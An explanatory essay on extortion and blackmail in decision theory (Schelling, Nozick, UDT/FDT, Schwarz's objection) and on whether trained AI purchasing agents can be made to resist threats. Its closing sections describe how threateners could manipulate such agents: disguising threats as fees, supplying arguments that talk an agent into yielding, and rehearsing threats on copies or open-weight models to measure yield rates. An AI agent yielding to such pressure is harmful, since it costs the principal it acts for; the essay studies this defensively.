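# Extortion resistance in trained AI agents: decision theory, evidence and proposed defences

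## What is extortion, and how does it differ from hard bargaining?

Extortion is getting something from another party by threatening to harm it. Strategists, economists and philosophers have studied it since the 1950s, in settings from nuclear deterrence to kidnapping. They have often asked what makes a threat work, when a sensible person gives in, and whether a habit of giving in attracts more threats. The same questions apply to AI agents, which are software systems that act for a person or an organisation, for instance by negotiating a contract. If outsiders learn that an agent gives in when they threaten it, they have a reason to threaten it. Extortion resistance is anything that removes that reason or reduces the harm from threats that are still made.

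The *threatener* makes a threat, and the *target* must decide whether to *yield*, which means doing what the threatener demands. *Extortion*, in the strict sense, is a demand backed by a threat to do harm that the threatener would have no reason to do if the demand could not succeed. Extortion is difficult to tell from hard bargaining mainly because it is hard to decide what counts as "harm" and as "no reason".

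### A demand for 10

Suppose a threatener demands 10 from a target. Carrying out the threat would leave the target 100 worse off and the threatener 5 worse off. The proportions match an example in *Factors of extortion scenarios*, an essay on how threats work. In that example, Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's $10,000 at a cost of $500 to herself, and she will press it unless he sends her $1,000.

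The threatener moves first and either makes the threat or stays silent. If it does make the threat, the target yields or refuses. If the target refuses, the threatener either drops the threat or carries it out.

| How the game ends | Threatener | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target yields | +10 | −10 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener drops it | 0 | 0 |
| Threat, target refuses, threatener carries it out | −5 | −100 |

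We can work out what sensible players would do by starting at the last move and reasoning backwards. Once the target has refused, the threatener would lose 5 and gain nothing by carrying out the threat, so it doesn't, which makes the threat *empty*. The target can foresee this and knows it would lose 10 by yielding and nothing by refusing, so it refuses. The threatener can foresee the refusal, so it has nothing to gain by making the threat.

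Suppose instead that the threatener has committed itself beforehand, in a way the target can see, so that it can no longer drop the threat. This makes the threat *credible*, and the target will lose 100 if it refuses. A target that considers only its losses from here on pays 10 to avoid losing 100. The threatener gains 10 by giving up the option to back down, which it would have wanted to use if the target refused.

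Most real cases lie somewhere between. If the target puts the chance of punishment at *p*, it loses 100*p* on average by refusing, so it does better to pay whenever *p* is above 10%. Once bound, the threatener gains 10 if the target yields and loses 5 if it refuses. If *q* is the chance that the target yields, the threatener gains on average by binding itself when 10*q* is greater than 5(1 − *q*), that is, when *q* is above one third, so the target doesn't have to be one that always gives in.

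### What makes a threat credible

Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1980, in a book first published in 1960) is the classic treatment of the problem. In Schelling's sense, a threatener has no incentive to do the harm, either before the event or after it. It does have an incentive to bind itself to do so, because the threat gets the result and a threat that works never has to be carried out. A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will shoot is making a threat, but one who says he will call the police is only giving a *warning*, since he would want to call them anyway.

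A *commitment* is an arrangement that credibly binds an agent to a later act. Schelling describes several ways to make one. The threatener can stake its reputation, sign a contract with a third party, or hand the matter to someone whose salary depends on carrying out the threat and who bears none of the further harm. It can also divide one large threat into a series of small ones, so that carrying out the first few does it little harm and teaches the target to expect the rest. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg, 1968), a lecture from 1959, gives an overlapping list. A blackmailer can bind himself, put up a forfeit, leave the victim unsure what the rational move would be, appear irrational, or actually be irrational, as Ellsberg thought Hitler was. In the running example, a forfeit of 6 would be enough, because the threatener would rather lose 5 by punishing than 6 by backing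 down.

Targets can use the same devices, but they have to do so before the threat arrives. Schelling remarks that a racketeer cannot sell protection to a customer he can never find at home. A person known to be obstinate may also never receive a threat. Once a committed threat has arrived, a target who refuses to believe it only brings on the harm. If both sides have bound themselves, the threatener loses 5 and the target loses 100.

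*Factors of extortion scenarios* includes among its rough conditions for workable extortion that the threat should hurt the target much more than the threatener. Here the ratio is 20 to 1. Schelling denied that any such ratio was necessary, and pointed out that a driver might successfully threaten to smash an old car with a new one. He seems right when nobody doubts the threatener's commitment, since the target then compares only the 10 it would lose by giving in with the 100 it would lose by refusing. When there is doubt, the harm to the threatener matters too, because the threatener will be tempted to skip a punishment that would hurt it badly.

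Counterthreats also raise the threatener's costs. Suppose the target can destroy 20 of the threatener's wealth at a cost of 10 to itself, and is certain to do so if the threatener carries out the threat. By the reasoning in the same essay, this amounts to a new game in which the punishment costs the threatener 25 and the target 110. Binding itself to the threat is now worthwhile for the threatener only if it believes the probability that the target will yield is above five in seven.

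Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, modelled bargaining with threats as a two-stage game. The threats determine what each side gets if they fail to agree, and that fallback affects the deal they reach. The model needs some way to enforce the threats. Abreu and Pearce (2015), in *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, found this to be much less of a problem when the same two parties deal with each other repeatedly.

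### Threat or offer?

Nothing so far distinguishes extortion from trade. Suppose a patient has a disease that will cost him 100, and a company sells the cure for 10. He can pay 10 or lose 100, which is the same choice the target faces. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry "Coercion" makes the same point with the phrase "your money or your life", which could come from a robber or a drug company. Threats and offers share a logical form, in which the proposer will bring about some consequence if and only if the other party acts in a certain way. The two cases differ in their starting points. The patient starts at −100 and can pay to move up to −10, while the target starts at 0 and the demand leaves it a choice between −10 and −100.

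Philosophers call this starting point the *baseline*. Robert Nozick, whose 1969 essay shaped the modern debate, took it to be the normal or expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the recipient worse off than that. But "expected" can mean what one would predict or what one may rightly demand, and Nozick described a case in which the two meanings give different answers. An owner who regularly beats his slave proposes to skip a beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer if the baseline is what one would predict, since a slave who refuses gets only the usual beating, but it is a threat if the baseline is what the owner owes the slave. Alan Wertheimer, whose 1987 book the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the standard work, chose the moral baseline. On his account, a proposer threatens when he says that he will leave the other party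 worse off than she ought to be, which usually means violating her rights.

A seller who says "110, take it or leave it" is making an offer on both baselines, provided the buyer had no deal to begin with and no right to one. The prediction baseline is misleading when the buyer is an old customer who expected to pay 100. The higher price leaves the customer worse off than expected, but the merchant is making a poorer offer, not a threat. *Coercion* (2026), an ethics course handout, presents this as Harry Frankfurt's objection to Nozick. A seller may also be committed to a final price. One of Schelling's standard examples of a commitment is a buyer who makes a single final offer and faces an extreme penalty for amending it. Sticking to a final price can forfeit a profitable sale, just as carrying out the threat leaves the threatener 5 worse off. So a commitment that may leave its maker worse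 off cannot be what distinguishes extortion, because hard bargainers make such commitments too.

Strikes are harder to classify. Schelling counts a costly strike over a few cents of pay among his threats, and a strike does leave a firm worse off than it could have expected. Whether the firm also gets less than the workers owe it depends on law and contract. It probably doesn't if their agreement has run out, and probably does if they signed a no-strike clause. Each side also tends to pick the baseline that suits it. The essay *Extortion and trade negotiations* describes a pay dispute in which the union appeals to a long-standing policy of decent pay, and management replies that the real default is a profitable company in a shrinking industry.

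A lawsuit can match the running example number for number. Say a claimant has a valid claim worth 3, would have to spend 8 on lawyers to win it, and demands 10 to go away. Fighting the case would cost the defendant 100. Suing loses the claimant 5, so he would leave alone any defendant who he knew would never settle, and on a predictive baseline his demand is a threat. On Wertheimer's reading there may be no threat at all, because the claimant has every right to sue. (If the claim were worth 50 he would sue regardless, and his letter would be a warning in Schelling's sense.)

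The predictive baseline fails in the case of a protection racket. On the gang's first visit, the shopkeeper faces a threat under either baseline. But after the gang has spent ten years smashing the windows of every shop that didn't pay, a shopkeeper who doesn't pay should expect broken windows, so the gang, like the slave owner, appears to be selling relief. The demand then counts as a threat only under the moral baseline.

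When the two baselines differ, Nozick uses whichever one the recipient prefers. That gives the right answer for the slave, but it is hard to see why preferences should count only then. Michael Gorr proposed that preferences should always count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's objection is fairly decisive. People would prefer free electricity, so on Gorr's proposal a power company would be coercing customers by cutting them off for not paying.

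### What "refuse threats" would have to mean

The distinction matters in practice because "don't give in to threats" is a popular rule. *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that the rule relies mostly on an unexplained habit of sorting proposals into blackmail and trade. By the time the target has to choose, the default outcome is no longer available. If the target considers only the remaining payoffs, abstaining from harm is indistinguishable from doing good, and not blowing up someone's car counts as a charitable gift.

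An agent that treats too many offers as threats will refuse to buy the cure at 10 and lose 100. If it treats too few as threats, it will pay any gang that calls its demand a service fee, or any negotiator who says he wants to help but cannot control what his army will do.

One commenter under the LessWrong post suggested asking what the proposer would do if it believed that the target could not respond to incentives. *Factors of extortion scenarios* similarly suggests that the default is what the proposer would have done if it were simply maximising its own utility. The strict definition of extortion takes this approach, but it needs a separate account of harm. Otherwise, a seller who insists on 110 would be an extortionist if they would have accepted 100 from a buyer who could not respond to incentives. The natural fix is to count something as harm only if it leaves the target worse off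 than if the two had had no dealings.

On that reading, the racket is still extortion in its tenth year, and the lawsuit over 3 is extortion whether or not the claim is valid. The price ultimatum and the ordinary strike are hard bargaining. So is a bystander's demand for $1,000 to pull a drowning child out of a pond, though several people in the LessWrong discussion wanted to call that blackmail or extortion. The definition also misses a man who enjoys blowing up cars and asks for $10,000 to spare yours, since he has a reason to do it whatever you answer. Another commenter in the discussion points out that a threatener could gain by changing itself so that it really does like doing harm, because its threats would then count as offers.

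Another suggestion from the same discussion is to consider what accepting a proposal encourages other people to do. If people learn that someone pays blackmailers, they look for damaging information about him, whereas if they learn that he trades, they stock things he wants to buy. He would like traders to choose him and blackmailers to choose someone else. This doesn't settle every case, but it explains why anyone would want to refuse blackmail but accept trade. It also shifts attention from the act to the *policy*, a rule that fixes in advance what an agent does in each situation it may meet.

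The exact line between extortion and hard bargaining may matter less than having one. *Extortion and trade negotiations* argues this because people adjust to the default once they know it. That is plausible for parties who share a legal system or the customs of a trade, but less so for an agent that deals with strangers.

### Decision theories and principals

Even if the demand for 10 is extortion and the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat, whether to pay still depends on which of the rival theories of rational choice is correct.

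An agent that follows *causal decision theory* (CDT) chooses the act with the best causal consequences, given what it now knows. If a threatener is bound to carry out its threat, refusing causes a loss of 100 and paying causes a loss of 10, so a CDT target pays. A CDT threatener that cannot bind itself would drop the threat when the time came to carry it out.

An agent that follows *evidential decision theory* (EDT) chooses the act with the best expected outcome, counting the choice itself as evidence about that outcome. EDT differs from CDT when an act is evidence of something it does not cause. For example, a target's readiness to refuse may be evidence that a threatener who is good at predicting the target will not threaten it.

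An agent using *updateless decision theory* (UDT) follows the policy that looked best before it knew its present situation. When threatened, it compares how policies of paying and refusing would have done across all the situations it might have met, rather than taking the threat as given. Those situations include ones in which a threatener foresees a refusal and never makes the threat.

These theories usually assume that the agent's own money is at stake. An AI agent may instead act on behalf of a person or organisation, called its *principal*. If a company's purchasing agent receives the demand, the agent decides whether to give in, but the company pays the 10 or suffers the 100. Their interests may differ. Schelling noticed that when a human negotiator is an employee whose reward depends more on reaching an agreement than on its terms, even a poor deal can look far better to him than no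 deal.

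## Why would an updateless agent refuse to pay?

A CDT agent that receives the demand for 10 pays it. An updateless agent with the same information may refuse, even if it is certain the threat is real, because it expects that agents that refuse will receive fewer threats. This reasoning depends heavily on how well threateners can predict what their targets will do. Philosophers disagree about whether the reasoning still applies once a threat has arrived.

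### From a coin toss to blackmail

Wei Dai first described the theory, though not yet under the name "updateless", in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a LessWrong post that *Timeline of decision theory* dates to 13 August 2009. He asked readers to imagine being an AI whose decision algorithm is a program, S, which receives a string X containing all the AI's memories and sensory data and returns an output. The AI models the world as a larger program that runs S, and works out what would happen in that larger program for each output S might return. An ordinary agent would first use X to rule out the worlds it is not in. Dai's agent skips that step and ignores a world only if nothing there depends on what S would return when given X.

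His example was Counterfactual Mugging, which Vladimir Nesov had introduced that March. A predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that has just seen heads gains nothing by paying. But before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth $4,950 on average, so an updateless agent pays. CDT and EDT agents refuse, although LessWrong's *updateless decision theory* page notes that both would have seen the value of agreeing if Omega had asked them beforehand.

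Dai's first version chose an output only for the input that had actually arrived. He revised it in 2010, and McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the revised version as a formula. The agent considers every possible mapping *f* from inputs to outputs and computes

EU(*f*) = Σ M(*f*, E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over the ways E that the world could go, M(*f*, E) is the weight the agent gives to E if it implements *f*, and U(E) is how good E would be. It finds the mapping with the highest total and then, whatever input arrives, looks up the answer. Such a mapping is a policy. A threat is just one of the possible inputs, so the agent's response to it is part of the policy from the start.

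Dai's original reason for developing updateless decision theory (UDT) was anthropic reasoning, not blackmail, going by his account in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Anthropic reasoning deals with what an observer should infer from its own existence and position. His 2012 *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* opens with a puzzle of that kind, Sleeping Beauty.

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation*, posted on LessWrong in March 2010, describes a model of blackmail that Eliezer Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. A Baron wants 10 from a Countess with whom he has had an affair, and each of them would lose 100 if it were exposed. The Baron has four tactics: always reveal the affair, never reveal it, reveal it only if she pays, or reveal it only if she doesn't. For each tactic, he works out what she would do if she took it as settled. She would pay only under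 the last, so he adopts it. His own potential loss of 100 doesn't deter him, because he expects never to carry out the threat.

The Countess loses because she treats the Baron's tactic as fixed, while he treats her choice as a response to his. One commenter asked why she couldn't have committed herself never to respond to blackmail. Another replied that whoever commits first wins, which is the starting point for the problem of commitment races. A third rejected the idea of "first", because an agent's source code already determines what it will do, and all it can do later is let others know. Updateless agents fit this third view because they behave as they would have committed to behave, without needing to commit beforehand.

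Soares and Fallenstein (2015) added a predictor in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. In their Counterfactual Blackmail problem, a researcher has the source code of a share-trading AI and can predict perfectly what it will do. He can release a virus that will cost both of them $150 million unless the AI wires him $100 million within a day. He is very averse to risk and releases the virus only if he is confident the AI will pay. A CDT agent pays once the virus is out. But if a CDT agent could choose beforehand which kind of agent would face the researcher, it would choose one that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein trace the idea of choosing by policy to the philosopher David Gauthier, who defended it in 1994.

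### Mechanical Blackmail

The best-known version comes from *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017). A blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her target, and its publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. She has written a program that will publish it unless the target pays $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. Since she doesn't want to incriminate herself, she first predicts, with perfect accuracy, whether the target would pay on receiving a blackmail letter. If she predicts payment, she starts the program, which sends the letter automatically; otherwise she does nothing.

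The program removes her option to back down, so the threat in the letter is not a bluff. A CDT agent reasons that its choice now cannot affect whether the program is running. Paying causes a loss of $1,000 and refusing causes a loss of $1,000,000, so the agent pays.

An EDT agent also pays. Being disposed to refuse is good evidence that no threat will come, but the agent compares its options only after taking into account that the letter has come. Given the letter, paying goes with a loss of $1,000 and refusing with a loss of $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee that both agents will pay, so both become targets. Both would have paid for a binding commitment to refuse if offered one before she made her prediction.

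An updateless agent chooses between paying and refusing as it would have before any letter arrived. If its policy is to pay, the blackmailer predicts this, starts the program and collects $1,000. If its policy is to refuse, she predicts that, leaves the program off and sends no letter, so the agent loses nothing. The agent therefore adopts the policy of refusing.

Yudkowsky and Soares reach this result with *functional decision theory* (FDT), a close relative of UDT. An FDT agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function and chooses the output that would lead to the best outcome. An accurate predictor has in effect computed the same function, much as two working calculators give the same answer to the same sum. The agent therefore can't sensibly assume that the prediction would stay the same if its decision were different.

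The difference from CDT shows up in the formulas. After observing *x*, a CDT agent chooses the act *a* that maximises

E[V | do(Act = *a*), Obs = *x*],

where V is utility and "do" means setting a variable by hand and changing only what it causes. An FDT agent chooses the *a* that maximises

E[V | do(FDT(P, G, *x*) = *a*)],

where P stands for its beliefs and G for a graph of what depends on what. In the FDT formula the agent sets the output of the function, so the prediction changes along with the act. The observation *x* has also moved. The CDT agent takes it as given that the letter has arrived, whereas the FDT agent is choosing what the function returns when there is a letter, and that choice affects whether there will be one. In the version of FDT that the paper's authors prefer, the agent chooses a whole policy, as in UDT. As far as they can tell, this makes a difference only in problems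 with several agents.

Choosing by policy does not always make an agent refuse. Soares and Fallenstein show this with a variant called Retro Blackmail, in which the researcher has a copy of the AI's original code. The AI can rewrite itself after he obtains the copy but before he decides whether to release the virus. A CDT agent reasons that the researcher is studying the old code, which it can no longer affect. If he is going to release the virus anyway, it would rather be an agent that pays $100 million than one that loses $150 million. It therefore turns down a rewrite that would make it refuse, and under some models of the problem it would pay up to $49 million to avoid that rewrite. The agent resists blackmail only if it also recognises that the old code, faced with the same choice, will make the same decision.

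### How accurate must the threatener be?

Real threateners make prediction mistakes. Suppose a threatener has probability *p* of correctly predicting whether the target would pay, whichever policy the target has, and makes a threat only when it predicts payment. Let *d* be the demand and *h* the harm that follows a refusal.

If the target's policy is to pay, it receives a threat whenever the prediction is right, and then loses *d*. The average cost is *pd*. If its policy is to refuse, it receives a threat only when the prediction is wrong, and then loses *h*, for an average cost of (1 − *p*)*h*. Refusing is better when

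(1 − *p*)*h* < *pd*, that is, when *p* > *h*/(*h* + *d*).

| Case | Demand | Harm | Accuracy above which refusing is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 10 | 100 | about 0.91 |
| Counterfactual Blackmail | $100 million | $150 million | 0.6 |
| Mechanical Blackmail | $1,000 | $1,000,000 | about 0.999 |

Small demands backed by large harms are the hardest to refuse, so a threatener can sometimes get paid by asking for less. In the running example, an updateless target refuses to pay 10 at an accuracy of 0.95. If the threatener asks for 5 instead, the break-even accuracy rises to just over 0.952, so the target pays.

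Yudkowsky and Soares use a slightly different model of error. Their imperfect blackmailer always threatens an agent that would pay, and occasionally threatens one that wouldn't. An agent that would pay therefore always loses $1,000, and refusing is better as long as she wrongly threatens refusers less than 0.1% of the time. With an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average. The FDT agent therefore refuses, even after it has received the letter and knows that she has made a mistake. The paper then gives 0.011% as an error rate at which the agent would pay. This must be a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110 on average.

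Both models are special cases of one condition. If payers receive a threat with probability *a* and refusers with probability *b*, refusing is better when *b*/*a* is less than *d*/*h*. For refusing to be better in the running example, refusers have to receive threats less than a tenth as often as payers. In Mechanical Blackmail, they have to receive them less than a thousandth as often. A threatener that can't tell payers from refusers threatens both equally often, so refusing is worse whenever the harm exceeds the demand.

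Threateners who don't try to predict the agent's response weaken the argument in a similar way. Suppose one threatener in ten threatens everybody and the other nine predict perfectly. In the running example, the agent then loses 10 on average whether it pays or refuses. In Mechanical Blackmail, refusing costs $100,000 on average, while paying still costs $1,000.

A threatener with more to lose needs to be surer that its target will pay. The mechanical blackmailer risks $1,000,000 to gain $1,000, so she needs to be more than 99.9% sure of payment before she starts the program. In the running example, the threatener loses only 5 by carrying out the threat, so it needs to be only a little more than one-third sure. Suppose it predicts with 80% accuracy and half of all targets would pay. Each threat then earns it 7 on average (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 5), so it has good reason to keep making threats.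 The target loses 8 on average if its policy is to pay and 20 if its policy is to refuse, so an updateless target pays. An updateless agent refuses only when refusing deters enough threateners, which Mechanical Blackmail is set up to ensure.

### XOR Blackmail

XOR Blackmail, a second puzzle, works differently. A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts whether she would pay $1,000 on receiving a letter from him. He sends the letter only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. ("XOR" means "one or the other but not both".) The letter explains all this and asks for the money.

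| | She would pay | She would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Termites | no letter | letter |
| No termites | letter | no letter |

An EDT agent pays because, given that the letter has arrived, paying would mean there are no termites and refusing would mean there are, and $1,000 is far less than the $1,000,000 in damage that termites would cause. But paying doesn't affect whether there are termites. If their probability is *t*, an agent that refuses loses *t* × $1,000,000 on average, while an agent that pays loses that plus (1 − *t*) × $1,000. In an earlier version by Soares and Fallenstein, a company scandal with a probability of only 0.4% replaces the termites and the demand is $100 million, so an EDT agent pays 99.6% of the time.

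CDT and FDT agents both refuse, and neither thinks that paying would have removed the termites. They disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The CDT agent believes it would still have received the letter and would have wasted $1,000, which means that a predictor it knows to be reliable would have been wrong. The FDT agent believes it would not have received the letter.

The puzzle became a standard argument against EDT. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced a paper on FDT, presented it as a problem that EDT gets wrong, although EDT solves several others that defeat CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that an EDT agent pays even if it knows that it will. The puzzle counts against EDT agents that wait for the letter before deciding. An EDT agent that chose its policy before the letter arrived would refuse, because at that stage a policy of paying is no evidence about termites.

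XOR Blackmail isn't strictly extortion, because the predictor makes no threat and the homeowner's decision doesn't affect whether there are termites. An agent can resist it just by refusing to pay for good news, as a CDT agent already does. Mechanical Blackmail is harder to resist because paying does prevent real harm.

### Schwarz's objection

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, published his objections after refereeing the paper by Yudkowsky and Soares for a philosophy journal. He had recommended major revisions, and the editors rejected it. (A later presentation of FDT, by Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, appeared in the *Journal of Philosophy*.)

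Schwarz's main example is an indiscretion that would ruin you if it became public. A blackmailer offers to keep quiet for a single payment of $1. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. An FDT agent refuses because people who refuse are rarely blackmailed. He replies that this is irrelevant, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He stipulates that the blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, so even an FDT agent might end up in this situation. He also stipulates that you are certain nothing like it will ever happen to you again, so refusing can't discourage future blackmailers.

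Schwarz accepts that a disposition to refuse can be valuable. Decision theorists have long held that an agent would sometimes be better off irrational, and he counts blackmail as one such case. If a blackmailer knows that her victim is stubborn enough to let the scandal break, she leaves him alone. His stubbornness is therefore useful to have, but on this view that doesn't make it rational to refuse when a blackmailer turns up anyway.

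The example requires a blackmailer who predicts with remarkable accuracy. If ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, an FDT agent refuses a demand for $1 only when the blackmailer's accuracy is above about 0.999999. If the blackmailer is wrong once in a hundred thousand cases, the FDT agent pays, as a CDT agent would. Schwarz can stipulate a more accurate predictor, so the objection stands, but it applies to fewer cases than the example suggests.

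Schwarz also questions the main argument for FDT, that its followers end up better off. Among people facing a blackmailer, those who pay lose $1 and those who refuse lose everything. FDT agents do better only if the comparison includes the threats they never receive. Schwarz grants that this is a reasonable comparison for an engineer deciding what to build, but he points out that FDT agents would do badly in a world where someone punished them for using FDT.

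Yudkowsky and Soares had anticipated this last point. No decision theory can do well against someone who punishes people for following it, so they claim success only in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends on what the agent does and not on how it decides. The mechanical blackmail problem is fair in this sense, because the blackmailer cares only about whether her target would pay. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that they have no formal definition of fairness. Schwarz replies that the criterion seems tailored to FDT, and that a defender of CDT could call the pair's favourite problems unfair, since the outcome also depends on things the agent can no longer control.

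In another example, a man knows that having children would make him miserable. He also believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had recommended against having children, he probably wouldn't exist, and he would rather exist and be miserable. So, as an FDT agent, he has children and is miserable. This result comes from the logical link FDT draws between his decision and his father's, not from choosing by policy, so the example is a weaker objection to refusing blackmail than to FDT as a whole.

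### What the defenders reply

A commenter on the blog post argued that a perfect blackmailer would never threaten an FDT agent, so the case can't arise, and that an imperfect one would do so too rarely to stop FDT agents from doing better on average. Schwarz had already accepted that FDT agents do better on average. He thinks a somewhat better test of a theory is how its followers do across many decision problems, regardless of how they got into them, though he admits that he can't prove this.

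Another defender, a LessWrong user called dxu, argued that the person facing the blackmailer need not be the real one. A predictor has to consider what the target would do if threatened, so the threatened agent may be the hypothetical one in the blackmailer's prediction. If it refuses, it is very probably hypothetical, and its refusal protects the real agent. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him merely hypothetical. That seems right for a human. dxu's argument is more persuasive when the threatener predicts by running a copy of a program, because the copy may be unable to tell that it is a copy, and much weaker when the threatener has only read about how the agent behaves.

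Another complaint is that FDT agents are deluded, because they act as if they could change the past. Yudkowsky and Soares respond that every agent has to imagine things that can't happen. In a deterministic world a CDT agent can take only one of its options, yet it makes sensible choices by imagining the others. Schwarz thinks the two cases differ. Imagining that you act differently is ordinary, but an FDT agent has to suppose that a mathematical function has an output other than its actual one. In standard logic anything follows from a mathematical falsehood, and he knows of no good account of how to reason from one.

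Yudkowsky and Soares describe working out these dependencies as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) expresses CDT, EDT and FDT in one graphical notation, which partly answers the complaint that FDT is too vague to assess. But anyone using such a graph still needs to know which arrows to draw. This is easy in Mechanical Blackmail, because the problem stipulates that the prediction matches the agent's choice. It would be much harder if the threatener were relying on rumour and a few past dealings.

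Schwarz proposes another way to make an agent resist blackmail, by changing what it wants. A CDT agent with enough pride, or a vengeful streak, would rather see the harm done than give in. Yielding would have to feel worse than losing a further 90 in the running example, and worse than losing a further $999,000 in Mechanical Blackmail. Such an agent needs no unusual decision theory to refuse, and a threatener who understands it will leave it alone. It also keeps refusing when threateners predict badly, whereas an updateless agent would start to pay.

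Another commenter suggested that the victim only needs to seem irrational. This bluff might work against someone who knows only the victim's reputation, but it fails against a predictor who can see how he makes decisions. The argument for refusing is strongest when the victim faces that kind of predictor.

Schwarz and defenders of FDT disagree little about the facts. Both accept that it would be worth binding yourself to refuse before a sufficiently good predictor looked at you, and that once a threat has arrived, refusing leaves you worse off than paying. Schwarz judges the act by what it can still change, so he no longer counts the benefits of being a refuser once the threat has arrived. Defenders of FDT judge it by the policy it belongs to. They add that an agent which plans to refuse but gives in when threatened was always going to pay, and that a good predictor would have seen this.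 They are right, but this doesn't prove that refusing is rational, because Schwarz can reply that such an agent would have been lucky to be less rational. He says himself that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises, and more examples are unlikely to change this. The dispute matters less to someone designing an agent before any threat has arrived, because both sides could advise building one that refuses, at least where threateners predict well.

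## Does the problem carry over to trained agents that act for someone?

Developers train an agent built on a language model, and so shape its dispositions, before it meets any threatener. It therefore matters less whether refusing is rational once a threat has arrived, and there is a good argument that the problem largely goes away. But a trained disposition is less reliable than the fixed policies of decision theory, and a threatener can study a widely used model far more closely than they could study a person.

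### The designer's argument

Suppose a developer who accepts CDT is deciding whether to train a purchasing agent to pay or to refuse when threatened. Threateners will look at the agent after its release, so the developer chooses early enough that the choice can affect whether they make threats. Ordinary causal reasoning therefore leads the developer to apply the same test as an updateless agent, and to train the agent to refuse if refusing would deter enough threats.

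One can read updatelessness as a theory of commitment. On this reading, it works out what an agent would have wanted to bind itself to beforehand, even for situations it never thought about, rather than which act is rational in the moment. Someone who accepts Schwarz's objection can therefore still build an agent that refuses. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, a Center on Long-Term Risk agenda on conflict between powerful AI systems, likewise treats a resolution to follow UDT as a commitment in itself. A person might have only willpower to keep such a resolution, but a developer can train it into the agent or not give the agent access to the money.

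As in Retro Blackmail, the CDT developer and the updateless agent disagree about threats that predate the developer's choice. Suppose some threateners studied last year's version of the agent, which paid, and have already bound themselves to threaten its successor. The developer treats them like threateners who threaten everybody. In the running example, where the demand is 10 and the harm is 100, refusing leads to a greater loss than paying if these threateners send more than a tenth of the threats a paying agent would receive.

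This difficulty should usually be temporary. For example, suppose users of a paying agent would receive 100 threats a year, and threateners have already committed to 20 of the first year's threats. Paying costs the users 1,000 every year. Refusing costs them 2,000 in the first year and nothing after that, provided all later threateners learn about the change. The total costs are equal after two years, and refusing is cheaper after that.

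Other circumstances also help the developer. Threateners who deal with many copies of an agent can learn from its refusals. Courts can often set aside an agreement that someone made under duress. If there is an even chance that a court will reverse the payment, yielding is worth only 5 to the threatener on average, so the threatener gains by committing to the threat only if the target yields more than half the time, rather than more than a third. An agent can refer large demands to a human, who can stall or call the police. The agent also has no savings or career of its own, so many threats that would frighten an employee don't work on it.

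These protections are weaker than they look. Courts can do little about a threatener whom nobody can find. A human who receives the referral still has to choose between losing 10 and losing 100, and a threatener who expects the human to pay has as much reason as before to threaten. The threatener can also set a deadline that expires before the human replies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) adds that a commitment may be credible only if no human can intervene. This gives threateners a reason to delegate threats to AI agents, and it makes a refusal less convincing if the target's agent can always ask someone for permission to pay.

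An agent that looks after the company's interests will try to prevent the company's losses, so it is also only partly relevant that the agent has nothing of its own to lose.

### How a trained policy can fail

In UDT, a policy assigns a response to every possible input. Training adjusts a model's responses to only a limited set of examples, and the model has to generalise to other inputs. An agent that has learned to refuse blackmail letters might later deal with a supplier who remarks that customers who skip the "priority fee" tend to have their deliveries go missing. If the agent mistakes this for ordinary pricing, it won't apply its policy on threats. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar "specification-execution gap". A principal may have committed to fair dealing, but whether the commitment holds depends on how the agent interprets it at the time.

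An agent may also recognise a threat and still reason its way to giving in. Many agents reason in writing before they act, and they may start from the situation they are already in, where giving in has a better outcome than refusing. *The Commitment Races problem* describes agents that choose by consequences as "cravenly submissive" to commitments they have already learned about. A threatener can encourage this by including Schwarz's objection in its message, arguing that the policy was meant to deter threats and has failed to deter this one, so there is no point in following it now.

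Even a sound policy can fail if the other side can't verify it in time. The Center on Long-Term Risk gives the example of two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. If verification takes time, both may lock in their demands before discovering that they are incompatible. Similarly, a threatener might bind itself after a developer has trained an agent to refuse but before it can check this. The agent then refuses, the threat is carried out, and the principal loses 100 and the threatener 5, although both would have acted differently with better information.

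The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks that attitudes to decision theory are not self-correcting, so a later agent's behaviour may depend on the attitudes of the AIs and people that came before it. If that is right, a developer who ignores an agent's attitudes to decision theory can't rely on a more capable successor to correct them.

### Trying a threat on a copy

A blackmailer can rarely practise on a particular person, who would remember the first attempt. But anyone with an account can repeatedly send the same threat to a deployed model. If the model is open-weight, meaning that its parameters are public, they can do this unnoticed on their own computers. A hundred trials are enough to estimate how often the model yields to a particular message to within about ten percentage points. That is accurate enough for many threateners. The one in the running example, for instance, only needs the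 target to yield more than a third of the time.

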